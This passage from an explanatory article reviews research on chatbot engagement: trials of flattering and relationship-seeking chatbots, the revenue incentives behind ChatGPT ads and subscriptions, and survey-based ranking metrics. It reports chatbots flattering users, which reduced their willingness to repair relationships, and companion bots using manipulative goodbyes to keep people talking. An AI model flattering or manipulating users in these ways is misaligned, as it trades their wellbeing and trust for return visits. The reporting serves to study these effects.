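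The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

| After eight exchanges with the approving chatbot | Difference from the disapproving one |
|---|---|
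| Belief that one was in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit readers had blamed them. Replies endorsing their behavior reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. The endorsement changed people's judgments, but a warm tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. A company could therefore try to remove the flattery while keeping its chatbot friendly, although the study of warmth suggests that ordinary training may not easily separate the two.

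The comparison has weaknesses. Part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and refusing to apologize is sometimes reasonable. Participants said they would return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

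In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one that presented several points of view, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

The flattered group rated its satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). It did not spend less time with other people. Its members felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this gap, narrower than in the neutral group, statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs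 repeating, but the flattered group felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, so flattery brought no matching gain.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the flattering version, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that went only by users' preferences would have picked the version that left people less satisfied with their friends and family.

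### Wanting more while liking it less

Preferences can also change with time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's freely available models, that made it joke, claim feelings and show personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted that pattern to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

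The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because the friendly versions had become less appealing and people had warmed to the formal ones. People found the two kinds about equally helpful.

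But the friendly versions increased attachment. They raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by six points and their interest in future AI companionship by nearly six. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in severe addictions people can keep wanting something after their liking for it has faded.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fall into this group by chance. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. The friendly versions produced about one additional case for every 23 people who used them, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

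After a month, the friendly versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional health. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health did not differ significantly either. People's mood improved slightly more during conversations with the friendly versions, but that advantage shrank over the month. The likely harm was lost time, because people were increasingly inclined to use something that they enjoyed less and that was not improving their lives.

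Participants had to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial measured their desire to continue, not whether they would return voluntarily. Their sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye, and 44% did, with no significant overall difference between the friendly and formal versions.

A moderately friendly version produced the most attachment, and commercial models have been moving toward that level of friendliness. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The trend is consistent with training on quick preferences, but the scores don't show how companies trained the models.

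### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a professional voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum.

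The most worrying results concern that last choice. People who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. This finding is a correlation, although it comes from a randomized trial. Someone whose friends were away that month, for example, might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

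The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reassuring. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for the text group, but they ended slightly less lonely (by 0.03 on a four-point scale) and less emotionally dependent (by 0.11 on a five-point scale). These estimates adjust for time spent, which the voice itself affected, so they are less reliable than a direct comparison of the groups. The apparent advantages of voice also faded among heavy users, particularly with the professional voice. Still, nothing in these comparisons suggests that the version people used most did the most harm.

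People who were assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything.

A month may be too short for a chatbot to affect friendships. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used it intensively at the start usually still did, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this continued use, each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The figure was 0.02 both for using the chatbot as a companion and for telling it personal things.

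Spending less time with other people in person explained most of the association. The researchers accounted for well-being at the start, which makes it less likely that the association merely reflects unhappy people using the chatbot more from the beginning. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the data might look much the same if people who lost a friend during the year felt worse and turned to Character.AI for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

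Even if chatbot use caused the whole association, the average effect would be very small. The survey suggests the effect might arise because users spend fewer hours with friends, and a longer randomized trial could test this.

### What users gain

De Freitas and colleagues, who exposed the manipulative farewells, had earlier found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to show whether the relief lasts. But the researchers are not promoters of these apps, and the finding deserves as much weight as their criticism.

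The benefit may be greatest for people with few alternatives. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and group discussions. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged or burdening their friends. One, who had given up therapy partly because of the cost, said having an outlet "felt a lot less lonely". Another wished for a person to talk to but had nobody. Some also described becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of an argument, but kept using the chatbot.

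The study is too small to show how common these experiences are, but it does raise a problem with the trials, which mostly compare one chatbot with another. For someone who can't afford a therapist, the more relevant comparison may be with having no support. Some trials of chatbots designed for mental health care have reported fewer symptoms of depression, though Vecchione and colleagues point out that company employees ran several of them. Those results may not apply to a general chatbot that wasn't designed or tested for treatment.

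The topic of conversation may also matter. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The politics group improved more than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the emotional group did not. Talking about feelings every day was therefore probably not harmful in itself, but it seems to have been less useful than talking about politics. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single conversation.

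### Whether what raises return also harms

The comparison with social media depends on whether chatbots have features that bring people back and leave them worse off. Flattery is the best-supported example. In randomized experiments, chatbot flattery made people more inclined to return and less willing to repair a relationship, and over three weeks it made them slightly less satisfied with the people around them. Outsiders have weaker evidence that ranked feeds have such effects. When researchers switched X's ranked feed on or off, users' well-being did not measurably change.

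None of these experiments measured both harm and whether the same people actually returned to the chatbot, so the evidence linking the two is incomplete. OpenAI employees say that users came back more often to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, but their account includes no measure of harm. Their account and the experiments together make the link likely for flattery. The case against relationship-seeking is weaker, because it increased the wish for more companionship but did not affect well-being within a month.

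Other ways of raising use appear harmless or even helpful. Chai greatly improved retention by avoiding replies that users wanted to replace, and ChatGPT's expressive voice increased use without making the average user lonelier. To tell such improvements from flattery, a company would have to ask people in its A/B tests how they were getting on with friends and family, and again several weeks later.

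Even that would miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people would probably include nobody affected. The trials also lasted a month at most. Their small average effects therefore neither confirm nor rule out that chatbots caused the deaths families have blamed on them in lawsuits.

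## How chatbot companies earn money and what that rewards

Showing one more post in a feed costs a social media company almost nothing, and the post may bring the user closer to an ad. A chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind every answer, so an extra message can lose it money. How much the company gains from a chatbot that flatters people or keeps them talking when they try to leave therefore depends on how its customers pay.

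### What one more message is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer costs a company 1 cent in computing power. One customer pays a flat $20 a month, another pays 3 cents a message, and a third uses a free version that earns the company 6 cents each time it shows an ad.

| How the customer pays | Income from one more message | Computing cost | Direct gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
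| Flat subscription | 0 | 1 cent | −1 cent |
| Usage fee | 3 cents | 1 cent | +2 cents |
| Ads on 1 answer in 10 | 0.6 cents | 1 cent | −0.4 cents |
| Ads on 1 answer in 4 | 1.5 cents | 1 cent | +0.5 cents |

The free version breaks even when one answer in six carries an ad. If ads appear more often than that, every extra message adds to profit, as extra scrolling does in a feed. Cheaper computing would lower the break-even point. If an answer cost half a cent, ads on one answer in ten would be enough.

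With a flat subscription, the company earns the most each month from subscribers who rarely use the chatbot, but it also needs them to renew. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, which cost the company $3 in computing and leave it $17. If 5% of such subscribers cancel each month, they stay for 20 months on average and earn the company $340 each. If a warmer chatbot reduced cancellations to 4%, they would stay for 25 months and earn it $425. Their use could then more than double, to 640 messages a month, before the added computing cost canceled out the gain.

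A flat fee gives the company no direct reason to prolong conversations, but a strong reason to make people unwilling to cancel. The company can do that by improving the chatbot's answers or by making a chatbot that people would miss as they would a friend.

Usage fees reward extra messages most directly, including long-winded answers and failed attempts that the customer has to repeat. But most of these customers are businesses and software developers, who see the bill and can compare it with the work they got done.

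### Who pays for ChatGPT

OpenAI earns money in all three ways. In December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI announced that more than 100 million people, or roughly 8%, were paying for it. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, points out that when a $20 subscriber spends more time on ChatGPT, OpenAI's costs rise but its income doesn't, unless the subscriber upgrades.

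Free ChatGPT users already get more computing power if they accept ads. When OpenAI began testing ads, it let free users turn them off if they accepted fewer messages a day, according to AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

People increasingly use ChatGPT for things an employer would not pay for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages from consumer accounts unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but personal ones grew about eightfold. Someone who asks for recipes or homework help may never subscribe, so ads are the obvious way to earn money from those questions.

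Only about 2% of messages in the same study concerned relationships or personal reflection, so more personal use does not necessarily mean more emotional use. Another 2% or so were about products to buy, which left most conversations with no obvious place for an ad.

### How OpenAI selects and prices ads

OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, to logged-in adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18 or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

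The software that picks the ad is separate from the model that writes the answer, OpenAI's Asad Awan said in a podcast (summarized in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, this software uses the conversation, the text of the ad and the page it links to. If the user has turned on personalization, it also uses their wider activity in ChatGPT. Advertisers do not see the conversations.

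Advertisers bid for each ad slot in an auction. Flow Agency's *ChatGPT Ads* quotes guidance, apparently from OpenAI, that describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Suppose a mattress maker bids $4 a click and a hotel bids $5, and the software predicts that 2% of users will click the mattress ad and 1% the hotel ad. Each showing is then worth 8 cents for the mattress ad and 5 cents for the hotel ad, so the mattress maker wins. In the usual form of this auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, here $2.50 a click.

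Advertisers can also pay for views, with a default maximum of $60 per thousand. OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or for results such as sales.

These prices make some messages far more valuable to OpenAI than others. One question about mattresses can earn it more than an evening of talk about a breakup, which may not be eligible for ads. In this respect, ChatGPT's ads give OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than a feed's ads give Meta to prolong scrolling. But they still give OpenAI a reason to encourage regular use, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about a breakup every evening is more likely to use it when shopping for a mattress.

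### About a dollar per user

By August 31, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year, a rate calculated by extending income from a recent period over 12 months. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, so it was earning less than $1 a year from ads per weekly user. Meta earned about $55 per daily user in 2025 ($196.2 billion divided by 3.58 billion people).

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Meta's figure counts only people who use its apps on a given day, while ChatGPT's counts weekly users, many of whom pay for plans without ads or live where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. Still, the gap is large enough to show how undeveloped ChatGPT's advertising was.

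Consumer accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If they sent at least as many in August 2026, ads earned OpenAI at most about a tenth of a cent per message on average. Outsiders can't tell whether that covered the computing cost.

Ad income has since grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the annualized rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The higher figure may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

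According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, by which time it assumes it will have 2.75 billion weekly users. The 2026 target looks out of reach. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from the day they launched, $2 billion from September and $3 billion throughout December, the total for 2026 would be about $1.3 billion.

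The 2030 forecast implies about $36 a year per weekly user, roughly 15 times the Cyber Monday rate. OpenAI could reach that figure by charging advertisers more, showing more ads or getting people to use ChatGPT more often. It has started showing more ads. In the summer of 2026, Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) found a significant rise in the share of answers with ads, though from only about two weeks of data. OpenAI has also tested placements that several advertisers share, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

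Higher prices depend on whether the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, just before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI's announcement mentioned an online shop that had earned three times what it spent on ads. The complaints and this one success are weak evidence of how the average advertiser does.

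### OpenAI's pledge on time spent

Before the ads began, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users would always have a way to avoid ads. On engagement, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and added that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

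The pledge covers time spent but not return rates, which OpenAI has said it watches. OpenAI could keep the pledge and still choose the version of ChatGPT that brought people back most often, as employees say it did with HH, a flattering version. Ads can appear in short conversations as easily as in long ones, so frequent visits may also matter more to advertising income than long visits.

Keeping ads separate from answers also gives users only limited protection. It should stop a hotel from paying for a recommendation. But OpenAI still decides how the model behaves, including whether it ends answers by offering to compare products. If such offers led to more conversations about shopping, they would create more places for ads without any advertiser influencing an answer. OpenAI could end up adopting them through ordinary A/B tests if it judged the tests by revenue.

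Critics doubt that the principles will last. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked on the study of ChatGPT messages, resigned from OpenAI as the ad test began. In her New York Times essay *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she wrote that she expected the first ads to follow the principles but worried about later ones, because the ad business would give the company strong reasons to override them. She recalled that Facebook had once promised people control over their data and a vote on its policies.

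OpenAI had already changed its mind about advertising once. In 2024 Altman called ads a last resort for the company.

OpenAI replies that its long-term focus is on products people and businesses will pay for. Its current revenue supports this. Ads bring in at most about 6% of the total, so OpenAI would lose more money from a 7% drop in its other revenue than from losing all its ads. The argument would be weaker if ad revenue came anywhere near $100 billion a year. It is also stronger for businesses than for free users, because a company that pays for its own ad-free version may not notice if the free one gets worse.

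OpenAI also reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). This is mildly encouraging, but the test had run for less than two months and there were few ads. A gradual change in how ChatGPT answers would probably not show up in these measures until much later.

### Revenue replaces weekly users as the main goal

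On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman called weekly users a proxy that requires "a second step to turn into revenue". In its August announcement about ads, OpenAI had used "north star" to describe protecting users' trust.

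OpenAI was spending heavily and preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027. Its revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion a year for two months, roughly 20% below plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini, but it expected to use up $45 billion in cash during the year and was having trouble raising another $20 billion. At an event that week, its finance chief said investors' second-largest concern, after trust, was how OpenAI would make money from its huge consumer audience.

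The new goal might weaken the incentive to get users to return more often. A free user who comes back one more day a week adds to the count of daily users but earns OpenAI very little, while a business that buys more coding help brings in money immediately. Managers judged by revenue may pay more attention to business customers.

But the memo also told staff to plan for six months instead of two years. Facebook's notification experiment took a year to show that sending fewer notifications increased use, so a team on Brockman's schedule might have dropped it as a failure. A person familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to add to its 1.2 billion users, and its advertising forecast depends on more than doubling that number.

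### Anthropic's refusal of ads

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would not show ads in its chatbot, Claude. *Claude is a space to think* (2026) argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic promised to explain its reasons if it ever changed the policy.

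The decision cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses. Huxiu cites figures that Anthropic disclosed when it sold shares to the public in November. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $17 billion in revenue from only about 40 million customers, 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue. In the year to September, more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic over $1 million, and about 250 of those paid over $10 million.

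The figures also show how much usage can raise a bill. Business users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spent less than $75 a month on average. Among those who did, the top 5% spent about 20 times as much. One person spending $1,500 a month brings in as much revenue as 75 OpenAI subscribers paying $20 a month.

This business gives Anthropic little reason to keep lonely people talking, but it rewards getting programmers to hand over more and larger tasks, whether or not each task needs so much computing. A firm that pays over $1 million a year has good reason to check whether its tasks do. Anthropic also sells flat subscriptions to individuals, so it too gains when people feel they can't do without Claude.

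### Meta and companion apps

Meta can profit from chatbot conversations without placing ads beside the chatbot's answers. Since December 16, 2025, it has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads.

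Meta can therefore make money from a chat that shows no ads. Suppose it normally earns 1 cent for each ad it shows, and one chat about hiking makes the next 100 ads worth 2% more. The chat then brings in an extra 2 cents, twice the computing cost in the earlier example. Users who confide in the assistant also help Meta make its feeds more absorbing.

ChatGPT's ads have moved somewhat in this direction. At first, they depended mainly on the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a stage when OpenAI did not yet use ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats for ads and planned to ask users before personalizing them. By August, the ads could be based on users' broader use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings.

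Companion apps usually have smaller audiences and depend more on subscriptions and paid extras. They sell the relationship itself. A customer can judge whether ChatGPT improved their spreadsheets, but may have no way to judge a companion except by how much they would miss it. Renewal is therefore an especially poor guide to whether the customer is better off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots made people want more companionship without improving their emotional health.

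Subscriptions can also discourage such a company from pressing users to stay. The forceful goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested gained less than a minute of use and made people much more inclined to quit. Losing a $20 subscriber for so little extra use would be bad business. If the company relied on ads, a few extra messages might be worth more, and losing a user who pays nothing would cost it less.

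### How easily users can leave

A chatbot company's best argument that it won't let its product get worse is that users could switch to another chatbot. They don't have to persuade their friends to move with them, as they might before leaving Instagram, so a chatbot is less likely to become the kind of collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

Software developers already switch between models within weeks. Huxiu cites data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Shortly after its release in September, GPT-6 Astra accounted for 23.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 5.9% at the same point after its release, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had risen to 33.4% in its fourth week. Developers can change models by editing a line of code, and they test the results.

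Ordinary users have more to lose by switching chatbots. A chatbot that remembers someone's job, health and family gives more useful answers than one that doesn't, but its memory also makes leaving harder, because the person would have to explain everything again elsewhere. The people who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o wanted the chatbot they knew, even though they had dozens of others to choose from, several of them free.

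## Metrics that do not measure engagement

A return rate cannot show whether people stay with a chatbot because it is useful or because leaving is a nuisance. To tell the two apart, a company needs information about something other than use. It can ask people what they thought of a post or an answer, have someone judge the quality, let users state what they want, or wait months to see how a change turns out.

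Netflix's early recommendation system relied on asking users for star ratings, but it was hard to get people to rate everything they watched. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that designers therefore turned to signals that users supply without extra effort, such as clicks and purchases. Social media companies have since gone back to asking users, and use software to estimate the answers that most users never give.

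### Surveys about single posts

In an item-level survey, a company asks users about one post, for instance whether it was worth their time. It surveys a small random sample of users and trains a model on their answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. This prediction gets its own weight in the ranking score, as does the predicted chance of a comment. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys.

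Surveys are harder to game than a like button because the company chooses whom to ask, so a group of supporters can't all decide to answer. But predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

The wording of survey questions also matters. People rarely give a post less than four out of five, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube therefore offered mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms tried different questions until they found one whose answers matched the quality measures they already had. Former Facebook employees say the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with misinformation. A company can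 use such a question to present a demotion it already wanted as something users asked for.

Even an undemanding metric can help, though. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Questions chosen because they predict return

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but there was no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since published some evidence.

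Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta's earlier rules inferred interests from behavior, and only 48.3% of the videos they identified as matches were correct, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. Reels now modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

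In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared a question aimed directly at retention with two older questions, using between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. They measured how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether a person would come back to watch videos the next day.

| Question asked after a video | Accuracy of the prediction |
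|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Whether people thought a video had been worth their time did not help predict whether they would come back.

Meta's engineers turned the answers into a ranking adjustment. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes, counted the two unlikely answers as no, and left out neutral ones. A model then estimates the probability *p* of a yes for each user and video, and the feed adjusts the video's score:

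- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the adjustment can reverse the order of three videos.

| Video | Original score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.57 |

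In a 14-day A/B test, reported content fell by 1.36%, and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Users therefore saw fewer videos they objected to and did not visit less often.

But the team preferred this question because it predicts whether users return, so using it improves engagement optimization rather than replacing it. Someone who uses an app every night and later regrets it can truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks of data do not establish longer-term value to users.

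*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) argues against judging a measure of value purely by engagement metrics, since the reason to have such a measure is that value and engagement may differ. It recommends checking whether people understand the question as intended, whether the measure covers everything it is supposed to, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. The Meta team did some of these checks, interviewing eight people about what its question meant to them and finding that answers had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time". However, its main test was next-day return.

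Because surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than behavior does, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check the engagement metric rather than replace it. If people rate their longer sessions more highly, the company can keep learning from its behavioral data. If they rate longer sessions lower, the content is more like junk food, and longer sessions are a warning. This check needs far fewer survey answers than ranking every post does, but managers have to be willing to act on a bad result.

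### Quality ratings and long holdouts

A quality metric gives a post the same score for every viewer. Google pays people to rate pages according to written guidelines. LinkedIn uses software to predict whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used signals such as how much search traffic a page receives. Quality metrics do not require users to answer questions. However, the company decides what counts as quality, and publishers who work out its rule can write to satisfy it.

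Platforms use these scores partly because predicted engagement is often a poor guide to quality. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, checked Facebook's published lists of the 20 most-viewed links and posts for periods in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% failed basic tests, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied its material.

Quality scores can also raise use in the long run. Facebook kept one random group of users on a feed with fewer quality adjustments, which mainly target clickbait and sites built to show ads. After a month, these users had seen about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active overall. A two-week launch test would have counted against the quality adjustments, and also against YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos.

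Facebook found this out only because it ran the holdout for so long, which meant leaving some users with a feed it believed was worse. The company can also learn only about the outcomes it measures in a holdout.

Broad measures of well-being or sentiment are rarely much help in deciding which product changes to launch. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Facebook staff called measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but would find it very hard to raise teenagers' well-being in general. A company that wants to base launch decisions on surveys will probably have to ask about specific harms, as Facebook's researchers suggested.

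### Pinterest's bet on saves

Pinterest, where people collect images on boards, has promoted these methods more than any other large platform. It worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a public guide to them. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that the company uses in-app surveys and quality labels, many assigned by hand. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, compares engagement ranking to a car crash that people can't look away from. He says nearly everyone would say no if asked afterward whether they would like to see another.

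Pinterest also promised to favor deliberate actions such as saving an image over less conscious ones such as viewing it, according to The Media Leader's *Pinterest stakes its business on solving mental health crisis*. Counting saves still measures activity. Favoring them is also good for business, since workshop participants said that high-intent actions such as bookmarking were among the most valuable for retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that 19.5% of Pinterest users who saved an image saw it again the next day, and that people who went back sooner were active on more days over the following month, though this may be because people who are already active go back sooner.

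Fortune's *Decision that tanked Pinterest stock price helped make it Gen Z winner* (2025) links a 26% fall in the share price to Ready's decision to turn off social features for users under 16. Two years later, Generation Z made up more than 40% of Pinterest's users. This is good evidence that the decision did not drive young people away, but weaker evidence that it attracted them. Such a change may also be easier to try on Pinterest than on Facebook, because people often use Pinterest to plan a room or an outfit.

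### Letting users say what they want

User controls include buttons for hiding a post, muting a word or switching to a chronological feed. On most platforms only a few percent of people use any control besides following accounts. Prompts and better placement have increased the use of controls as much as tenfold on one platform. Defaults matter even more. Hardly any Instagram users chose to hide like counts, but when Meta hid the counts automatically, 35% of people left them hidden.

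A few people's clicks can still improve everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model on presses of the small X in the corner of a post and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral posts by 8–10%. But users choose when to press the X, so they can organize to press it on posts by people they oppose. Some platforms limit how much such signals can count or give less weight to accounts that abuse them.

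Language models now let people describe what they want from a feed in their own words. On Meta's Threads, users can publish a request that begins "Dear Algo" or make one privately. *Dear Algo* (2026) reports that 84 of 89 matches checked, all of which the system had accepted between a request and a post, were exactly right. But the main outcome in its study of users was still a measure of engagement, the change in their number of sessions in the week after a request.

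*Compass* (2026) describes an experimental video feed that people steer by listing what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. The feed showed people significantly more of the videos they had asked for than a comparison system did, and they spent a larger share of their viewing time on those videos. These results answer the objection that someone else must define what is good for users, at least for users willing to write such a list, but they do not show that people were better off afterward.

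### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Bridging-based ranking lets users define quality, but requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began on Twitter as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful.

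Nobody tells the software what these points of view are. It infers them from the ratings, by placing people who agree about many notes close together on a scale. It predicts each rating with this equation:

rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful or 0.5 for an answer in between. The leniency term allows for people who find most notes helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's quality is what remains. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the system publishes a note if its quality is at least 0.40, rejects it at −0.08 or below, and waits for more ratings if the quality is in between.

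Suppose 80 people with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 people with a viewpoint of +1 rate two notes. The baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Helpful votes from the 80 | Helpful votes from the 20 | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 (95%) | 3 (15%) | 79 | −0.40 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |

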